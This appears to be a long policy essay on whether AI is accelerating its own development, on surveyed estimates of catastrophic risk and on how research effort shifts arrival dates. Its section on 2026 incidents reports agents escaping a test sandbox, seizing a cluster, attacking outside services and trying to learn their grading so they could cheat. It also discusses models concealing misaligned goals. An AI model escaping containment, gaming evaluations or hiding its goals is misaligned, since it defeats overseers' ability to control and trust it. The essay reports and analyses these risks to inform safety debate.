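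Nearly all the evidence on automation comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the best-known figure, that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus replies that Anthropic has shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. He is right that the share of code is a poor measure of research, because a person who writes only a fifth of the code may still make all the important decisions.

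Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, covers more of the work. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI leading the work, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. It either led or collaborated in more than 90 percent, but none of the work had reached AL5.

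In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls this finding the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve. Anthropic also compiled it from its own internal records, including Slack messages.

OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, are similar. The company said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki published his warning about the dangers of faster progress at the same time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in its research organization. This ratio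 measures how much researchers use agents, not how much the agents achieve, because an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's.

People were still steering the work closely. They intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

IFP separates the engineering part of AI research from research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. It finds strong evidence of progress in engineering. Given the same amount of time, Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people at making AI training run faster. The evidence on taste is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April, up from 50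 percent for the company's 2025 models. In another Anthropic project, on an open problem in AI safety, models improved performance by 97 percent in about the time two human researchers took to improve it by 23 percent. But that project had a numerical score to improve, so the result is weaker evidence of how well models choose a research direction when nobody can score the choice.

IFP considers the July letter's claim about automation uncertain but empirically supported. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as the date for full automation, and in a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

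### Whether progress has sped up

To measure a speed-up, researchers need a scale that still works after models have mastered any one benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

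According to IFP, Epoch's independent testing showed no recent speed-up as of August, while Anthropic's benchmarking placed its Mythos models on a new, higher trendline. METR later estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, which supports the company's finding. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. AI would be adding at least half of the old pace at the central estimate, but might be adding as little as 15 percent of it at the bottom of the range.

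Unreleased models explain part of the conflict. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. Including Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A speed-up that began inside Anthropic during the summer would appear in Epoch's data only when Anthropic released the models. But the public cannot check METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

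Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, because AI can easily produce more lines of code for the same job.

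Even if Kwa is right, doubling what researchers produce does not double the pace of research, because research also depends heavily on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. In the simplest economic model, which weights each input by its share of the cost, doubling researchers' output would raise total research effort by only about 26 percent. AI could have caused most of a twofold speed-up only if it did more than save researchers' time, for instance by helping them learn more from each experiment.

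Naam's evidence about real tasks, described in the previous section, seems to suggest the opposite, but he used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable detail. The length of the tasks AI can reliably finish may also be a poor guide to the pace of research. Thousands of agents doing short tasks could speed up a laboratory considerably, even if none could work reliably alone for an afternoon.

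### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop could already sustain itself. Training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they assumed that 1 percent more research effort yields 1 percent more efficiency. In past data, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the ECI. With these numbers, the loop sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

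The economists then compared this threshold with a survey published with Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. The economists think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger.

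The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. A fourfold gain for engineers is a smaller gain for research as a whole, and applying it only to the third of costs that goes on salaries cuts the figure to 3 percent a point. But the paper also cites a recent estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if research inputs still only tripled. The table applies the same method to several assumptions.

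| Assumed effect of AI on research | Gain per ECI point | Self-sustaining at a 15 percent threshold? | Self-sustaining at a 7 percent threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research effort rises fourfold over 16 points | 9 percent | no | yes |
| Researchers' output rises fourfold over 16 points, with chips unchanged | 3 percent | no | no |
| All research effort doubles over 16 points | 4 percent | no | no |
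| All research effort doubles over the latest 4 points | 19 percent | yes | yes |

The last two rows describe the same doubling. If most of the benefit came from the newest models, the average since early 2025 could be far below the threshold even if the latest gains were above it. The economists expect the effect to grow with capability, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their paper appeared in September, about two months before METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled. That estimate makes a strong loop more plausible, but it does not measure how much each new point now contributes.

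In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The table's 3 percent figure is a fifth of the higher threshold, a gap close to the lower end of his range. He still expects very rapid progress, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

A feedback loop that passes the threshold can still weaken later. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves half of what the hardware allows, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI will probably speed up the parts of research where results are easy to check, until the other parts limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could improve rapidly at coding and mathematics while improving much less at messier work.

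These limits weaken the case for an endless explosion more than the case for pacing, much of which does not depend on the speed-up sustaining itself. If progress ran at three times its old pace for a year and then slowed, safety teams would still have had one year to handle three years' worth of new capabilities. Rapid progress confined to coding could also sharply increase AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, one of the dangers that worry IFP.

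Forecasts of the loop also depend on the exact claim being forecast. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. In 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, how likely it was that effective compute, which combines chips with the efficiency of the methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Someone could consistently accept both Clark's number and the superforecasters' if they expect AI to take over the research but chips to limit its speed.

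### Readings that would show the loop taking hold

The clearest sign that AI was speeding up its own development would be progress that kept accelerating at a company whose staff and chips had stopped growing. Companies are unlikely to hold both fixed by choice, so outsiders have to estimate how much of any speed-up comes from added chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues list the numbers they would most need: how fast training methods are becoming more efficient, how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They believe companies could publish these figures without revealing too much.

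In November, OpenAI published how much its pretraining perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, had improved over time. It called on other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace AI development, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. If perplexity fell faster and faster for the same amount of compute, that would be good evidence that research was speeding up, though the measure would miss improvements in reinforcement learning.

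Companies could also test the threshold directly by measuring how much more research their staff complete with a new model than with the previous one. A gain of 15 percent or more for each ECI point would meet the economists' condition. Several such gains in a row, continuing after the easy improvements had run out, would be hard to explain as a temporary speed-up.

Measures of automation are easier to collect than measures of the pace of AI progress, and would probably change earlier. Work at AL5, agents that plan research, and a steep fall in human interventions on long tasks would all show that people were becoming less necessary. But if Claude came to lead most of Anthropic's research and the company's ECI scores still rose only at their earlier rate, that would be evidence that chips or some other bottleneck was limiting progress.

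Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires neither full automation nor a self-sustaining loop. Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's report alongside the policy and wrote that the company appears to have crossed that threshold.

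## How large the risk is at full speed

A speed-up in AI research is alarming only if the models it produces are dangerous. The danger premise is that development at full speed carries a large enough risk of catastrophe to justify real sacrifices to reduce it. IFP describes three routes to serious harm. New models could give attackers abilities, such as designing viruses, faster than anyone can build defenses. Companies could lose control of models that act against their wishes. A company could also keep its best models to itself and gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

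People usually argue about the total risk, but the case for slowing depends on how much of that risk slowing would remove:

benefit of slowing = risk at full speed − risk at the slower speed

Suppose powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whenever people build it, and no preparation changes that. A year's delay would only postpone any catastrophe by a year. Now suppose the risk is 5 percent and a year of preparation would halve it. This risk is a quarter as large, but the delay would reduce it by 2.5 percentage points. Someone who holds the first belief may have a reason to oppose building powerful AI at all, but a temporary pause would not reduce the eventual risk.

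The total risk is still an upper limit on how much risk a delay can remove. Most published estimates give only the total.

### What researchers expect

The most widely quoted figure comes from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. The latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question, about half of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and about a quarter at 25 percent or more.

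Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who did not reply would have given a number below 10 percent, only about 4 percent of those invited would put the risk at 10 percent or higher. That assumption is implausible, but nobody can estimate the true share from the response rate alone. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals used to find participants.

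Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's 2023 round and reported the complaint that speculative dangers distract people from present ones, such as discrimination and threats to privacy. Even if that complaint is right, it has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high. Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the robustness of her method.

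The answer also depends on who is asked and how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. At a public event at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. The mean answer before the discussion was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests several likely reasons for the gap, including that the audience had chosen to attend and that AI had improved since the 2023 survey.

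*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. These answers add little independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing and may be repeating the estimates in it.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not settle the danger premise, because the question does not specify how fast development goes. One researcher might think that full speed carries a 30 percent risk and that a slowdown would cut it to 6 percent. If she thinks a slowdown is 50 percent likely, she answers 18 percent. Her colleague might give the same answer because he expects an 18 percent risk at any speed. The survey would not show that she has a strong reason to support slowing and he has none.

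### Estimates that compare two futures

A few estimates cover both slow and rapid AI progress, which makes them more useful here. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to directly cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the two scenarios the panel considered. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk at 2 percent after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress.

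These scenarios do not isolate the effect of delay, because they differ in what AI can do by 2030 as well as in how quickly it develops. Experts might consider the slow scenario safer because people have more time to prepare, or because AI that is weak in 2030 may never become very powerful. Their written reasons give some support to the first explanation, since both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

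In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate 24 kinds of risk over five years, with and without new safety measures. Each expert estimated only the risks they knew about. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise. For dangerous capabilities, a category that includes AI's ability to deceive people and to design weapons, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent if governments and organisations added no new measures, and 12 percent if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For misaligned AI, the estimates were about 17 and 9 percent.

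A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single very expensive cyberattack could qualify, so the figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction. The drop is encouraging if you believe people can reduce the danger, but it also raises a problem for advocates of slowing. The experts thought that affordable measures would remove nearly half of the risk, and nothing in the scenario required AI companies to slow down. If they are right, the benefit of a slowdown is only the risk it removes beyond what those measures would achieve. However, Saeri and colleagues described the measures only briefly, so some experts may have assumed they included a slowdown.

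The AI Futures Project gives by far the largest pair of numbers. In its worked example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over along the way. If companies had to keep their risk under a cap and justify their plans with safety cases (documented arguments that their operations are safe enough), the chance would fall to about 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China.

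The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. Delay alone would account for only part of the 35-point difference, because safety cases would also give companies a reason to withdraw a model they had caught misbehaving and to use safer designs even when those cost more. A pause that didn't require safety cases might remove much less of the risk.

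Even defining an AI takeover is hard. It could count as complete when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data center, or only when a billion people are dead. The later threshold is easier to recognise, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses the 75 and 40 percent figures as inputs to an economic model and describes them as judgments, not estimates. He treats 75 percent as the top of a range and adds a lower-risk scenario of 25 percent at full speed and 10 percent under safety cases. The table gives both pairs of risks and the difference within each pair in percentage points.

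| Source | Event | Higher-risk future | Lower-risk future | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Rapid progress: 10 percent | Slow progress: 2 percent | 8 points |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030 | No new measures: 21.5 percent | Pragmatic measures: 12 percent | About 10 points |
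| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | Full speed: 75 percent | Safety cases: about 40 percent | About 35 points |
| Gan's lower case | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | Full speed: 25 percent | Safety cases: 10 percent | 15 points |

The estimates in the table differ much more on the total risk than on whether people can reduce it. In every pair, the risk is about two-fifths to four-fifths lower in the safer future. So a reader who finds 75 percent absurdly high could still see a substantial benefit in slowing. But each pair combines delay with something else, such as weaker AI or better safety rules, so none of them shows how much a year of delay alone would reduce the risk.

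Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under his group's preferred plan, in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone but thinks every alternative is worse.

### Judgments from inside the companies

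In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of recklessly racing to build systems they could not fully control. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gives a figure of at least 10 percent, which he calls "ridiculously high". Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss.

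*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate assumes roughly the situation the danger premise describes, whereas most of his peers give one number for whatever future they expect. Amodei earlier gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

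These people have seen models and internal failures that outsiders have not, but they are not a representative sample of company staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with Irving, Nanda and ten other current and former employees. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the series, acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. People who think AI might kill everyone are presumably more likely to take a job in safety and to agree to an interview about it. Some outsiders suspect that talk of extinction is a form of advertising for a powerful product. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

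People can support pacing without holding an extreme estimate of the risk. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the July letter, sees about a 40 percent chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction or worse. Ball, another signatory, thinks that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well", as quoted by Mowshowitz. Ball still supports pacing because he thinks the outcome depends in large part on prudence, and he doubts that the world will be prudent without effort.

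Researchers more generally are often both worried and optimistic about AI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 people who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

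### Why the numbers differ so much

These estimates are judgments, not measured frequencies. Nobody has yet built powerful AI, so nobody can count how often it leads to catastrophe, or check whether such events happen one time in ten when people give them a 10 percent chance. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, and Thomas calls his own number "very approximate vibes" that will change from day to day.

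The estimates vary partly because they use different definitions of catastrophe and different time limits. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes only events that kill more than 800 million people, while an event could meet Saeri and colleagues' definition without killing anyone. The time limits range from three years to the rest of the century.

People still disagree when they answer the same question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought sceptical and worried forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. In the median pair of one sceptical and one worried forecaster, the estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed by 22.7 percentage points. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views together. One of the best they found would narrow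 the gap by only about 1.2 points.

The spread in the estimates mostly reflects informed people's very different starting assumptions about what powerful AI would do. It is not a margin of error around a known value, and averaging the estimates would not reveal the true risk. Anyone who accepts or rejects the danger premise has to explain why all the forecasters on the other side are wrong.

### What AI agents did in 2026

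The most direct evidence about control comes from the events of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models when many copies broke out of their closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that investigators from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test graded them so that they could cheat.

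Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that it discovered this only after the attack. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later reported similar but less involved incidents, according to IFP. Sanders wrote in his August letter that Meta's models had also escaped the company's control.

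OpenAI slowed some of its work afterwards, and in August it applied its "critical" capability threshold to Astra and restricted access to the model. That rating concerns how much damage a model could do, not how likely it is to do damage without being asked.

Advocates of slowing see these incidents as early forms of a failure that will get worse as AIs become more capable. Kokotajlo argues that the Hugging Face attack combined several kinds of misbehavior that researchers had previously seen only separately. He expects future AIs with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously. IFP, which takes a more cautious position, thinks significant harm would become more likely if automated research improved models much faster than companies improved their monitoring.

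Opponents of a slowdown can reasonably reply that the agents were in a hacking test, acted to raise their scores and showed no sign of seeking power over people. The companies found the weaknesses and could fix them, much as aircraft engineers learn from accidents. On this reading, the incidents are a reason to build better test environments, which companies can do without slowing down.

The evidence partly supports each reading. A leading company failed to notice for months that its models could communicate with one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have their models well under control. But several incidents in one summer do not establish a rising rate of failure. Companies were running many more agents than before, and after July they had good reason to look harder for past escapes. A fairer test would be to give successive models the same task under the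 same conditions and compare how often each exceeds its instructions.

Even if every failure so far was fixable, speed could still matter. Suppose a company needs two months to find and repair a serious fault. If a much more capable model arrives every six months, the company can finish each repair in time. If one arrives every two weeks, the company is always repairing the safeguards of a model it has already replaced. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that human frictions used to provide time for repairs automatically and that automated research would remove it. The opponents' reading is therefore safest if AI research does not speed up much, so it depends on the feedback premise being wrong or weak.

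Kokotajlo argues that companies may not be able to keep fixing failures as they appear, because some may stay hidden. A model that understood its situation well enough could realise that its goals differed from its developers' and behave well until it no longer needed to. Developers would then have no small failures to learn from before a large one. The Hugging Face attack is only partial evidence for this. The communication went unnoticed for a long time, but that could be due more to poor monitoring than to deliberate concealment.

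### Whether anyone can test the claim

Critics often object that if misbehaving models are evidence of danger and well-behaved models might be pretending, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against the danger. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, says that scientific claims must be falsifiable so that they do not resemble religious arguments. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize have also argued that predictions of AI catastrophe cannot be tested.

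Critics also complain that predictions of extinction lack detail, which makes them harder to question than a promise to land people on Mars, where one can ask whether the rocket exists. One suggested route to extinction is an engineered virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily produce one, because every step and condition has to be right. If it were easy, he says, designing drugs would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI would not have to do the laboratory work itself. People already ask models which experiments to run, so a much smarter model might trick someone into making the virus.

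Larsen's reply shows that laboratory work need not stop an AI, but it does not show that the whole route is probable. The AI would still need to have this outcome as a goal, avoid detection and get a difficult design right, perhaps with few trials. Xing's objection is based on how hard the work is for people and today's tools, so it is much stronger against current models than against the superintelligence Larsen has in mind.

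The objection about testing is correct for the final claim, since nobody could run the experiment and publish the result, but it is less convincing for the steps that lead there. Researchers can check whether models exceed their instructions, whether they act differently when they think nobody is watching, and whether monitors catch them. If capable models kept passing such tests, including tests designed to detect whether they were only pretending to behave well, the case for danger would weaken. Advocates would make their claim more scientific by saying in advance how much good behavior would lower their estimates, and by how much.

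Opponents of a slowdown have a similar obligation, because the claim that full speed is safe is no easier to test. A regulator who waits for proof of danger in effect assumes that the risk is low until something goes badly wrong. Aviation authorities avoid this by requiring manufacturers to show that a new aircraft is safe, which they can do partly by measuring how often its components fail. AI has no equivalent failure rates. IFP calls the risks from automated research "hard to evaluate with existing evidence" but plausible enough to justify preparation. This conclusion is weaker than either side wants, and it supports measuring the danger more than it supports stopping development.

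## How much extra research effort brings the date forward

Slowing AI can lower the risk only if somebody can change its pace. The effort premise is that adding research effort, money or compute makes powerful AI arrive earlier, and withholding them makes it arrive later. Few people would deny this for the industry as a whole, since progress would nearly stop if all the funding did. People disagree about smaller changes, such as one researcher turning down a job. The founders of Mechanize think these changes barely matter.

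The marginal effect of a contribution is how much it changes the date when powerful AI arrives. This effect is often small because others would have done the same work anyway, perhaps a little later. Suppose a researcher finds a better training method in March that a rival would have found in May. She has brought the method forward by two months, but powerful AI by much less, because powerful AI also depends on chips and on other discoveries whose dates have not changed.

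Grace thinks people are too quick to treat a small effect as no effect. She complains that they count a delay as zero time if it can't last forever. She suggests that real effects are usually finite quantities, which people can try to estimate.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers call improvements in methods and training data algorithmic progress, and measure it by how much less compute a company needs to reach the same capability. Compute and efficiency combine by multiplication:

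effective compute = training compute × efficiency

A company that uses four times as much compute, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated efficiency gains from over 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), so efficiency nearly tripled each year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement in models than better methods did.

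These results cover only pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found faster progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives their main estimate as sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. The essay's author guesses that the true rate is about tenfold once later training stages are included, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

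The uncertainty is so large partly because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. Some studies also assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower, which the essay's author calls potentially devastating for one of the essay author's own papers.

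*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a much higher figure for a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A researcher there took models from 2023 to 2025, found the one that reached each level of capability with the least compute at each date, and fitted a line for each level. The median line implied that the required compute fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implied about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

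Catching up is usually easier than going first, because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can train on text written by the stronger model. Commenters on the forum version of the post pointed out that the results at individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and that newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks. One critic accepted that catch-up progress was well above threefold but thought the post's method overestimated it.

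The catch-up rate matters most to a government that wants to limit AI by limiting compute. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 20-fold a year, a company with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 18 months. If it falls threefold a year, the company would need more than four years. Neither rate measures how soon anyone could build a model better than the current best.

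### Where the gains come from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, they should have improved about a million-fold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI's essayist therefore suspects that the usual picture of researchers steadily discovering better algorithms is misleading.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They trained small models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

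The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Better balancing the size of the network against the amount of training text added a further 3.7-fold, and the other changes added 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these improvements account for a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

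Much of what looks like a stream of discoveries may be one discovery whose benefits grew each year as companies bought more chips. On this view, extra money for compute brings powerful AI forward both by enlarging the training run and by getting more out of existing methods. Adding an ordinary researcher would have a below-average effect, because most new ideas add little, while a few people might find one as important as the transformer.

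The experiments cannot establish this firmly, because they used small models and the 352-fold figure depends on extending a line across several orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which the Epoch essayist believes accounts for most of the gains. Companies have replaced raw web text with carefully filtered and AI-written text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. He also observes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale. If data matters most, a company can speed up progress directly by paying more people to write and check training material.

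### From effort to a date

To turn effort into time, one needs a model of how research adds up. Gan provides one for the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates AI programming to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed of progress in the model is

speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is the capability of the company's best AI, and φ(F) is how productive that AI makes research. K is the company's total compute, and x is the share it devotes to improving capabilities. The exponent ε describes diminishing returns. Gan sets it to one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. He calls the last term, (x × K)^ε, research capacity. In his calibration, compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year.

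Getting through the takeoff period requires a fixed total of research capacity, added up month by month. A company that devotes a smaller share to research must reach the same total, so it takes longer. If research capacity grows at a rate γ, the total accumulated by month T is proportional to x^ε × (e^(γT) − 1). Setting this equal to the total for a company at full speed, which uses a share x₀ and arrives after T₀ months, gives the arrival formula:

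e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

At full speed the company spends 50 percent of its compute on research and arrives after 18 months. Research capacity grows by a factor of 2.83 in that time, so the last bracket is 1.83. Cutting the research share to 25 percent multiplies that bracket by the square root of two, to 2.59. Adding 1 gives 3.59, and research capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor.

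Halving the research budget therefore delays arrival by only about four months. One reason is that research has diminishing returns, so half the compute still provides 71 percent of the research capacity. The other is that compute keeps growing, so the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. The feedback from better AI, φ(F), cancels out of the formula because it is the same at each level of capability no matter when the company reaches it. It still affects the delay indirectly, because it determines how long the takeoff period lasts at full speed.

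The same reasoning gives the effect of a very small change. If research capacity is higher by a small fraction d throughout, the company saves approximately

d × (1 − e^(−γT₀)) / γ

With Gan's numbers, d is multiplied by 11.2 months, so an extra 0.1 percent of research capacity brings arrival forward by 0.0112 months, or about eight hours. If compute were not growing, the saving would be 0.1 percent of 18 months, or 13 hours. An extra 0.1 percent of research compute, rather than research capacity, saves only about four hours because of diminishing returns.

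The eight hours depend on several assumptions:

- The extra 0.1 percent lasts for the whole takeoff period, and nobody else does less research as a result.
- Compute doubles every six months, however fast or slowly the company develops AI.
- The company keeps its research share constant.
- Progress is smooth, without lucky breakthroughs or long periods when researchers are stuck.
- The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, a figure that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

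Changing the numbers does not change the result much. A takeoff period of 36 months would raise the saving to 11 hours, and removing the diminishing returns would lower it to between five and six hours. The assumption about compute is more doubtful. A company that slowed down a lot would have weaker products to sell and might buy fewer chips, so halving its research could delay arrival by more than four months. The formula also leaves out everything that happens before AI automates AI programming, which includes the work of most people who are now deciding whether to speed AI up.

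### When others would have done the work

If the company that will build powerful AI first has 1,000 equally productive researchers, each provides 0.1 percent of its research labor, but labor is only one of its inputs. If salaries are about a third of the cost of developing models, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, then under the simplest economic model each researcher's work brings powerful AI forward by about a third of the eight hours, or just under three. If one of them instead turns down the job at the start of the takeoff period and the company hires someone equally good three months later, the refusal delays powerful AI by about 17 minutes.

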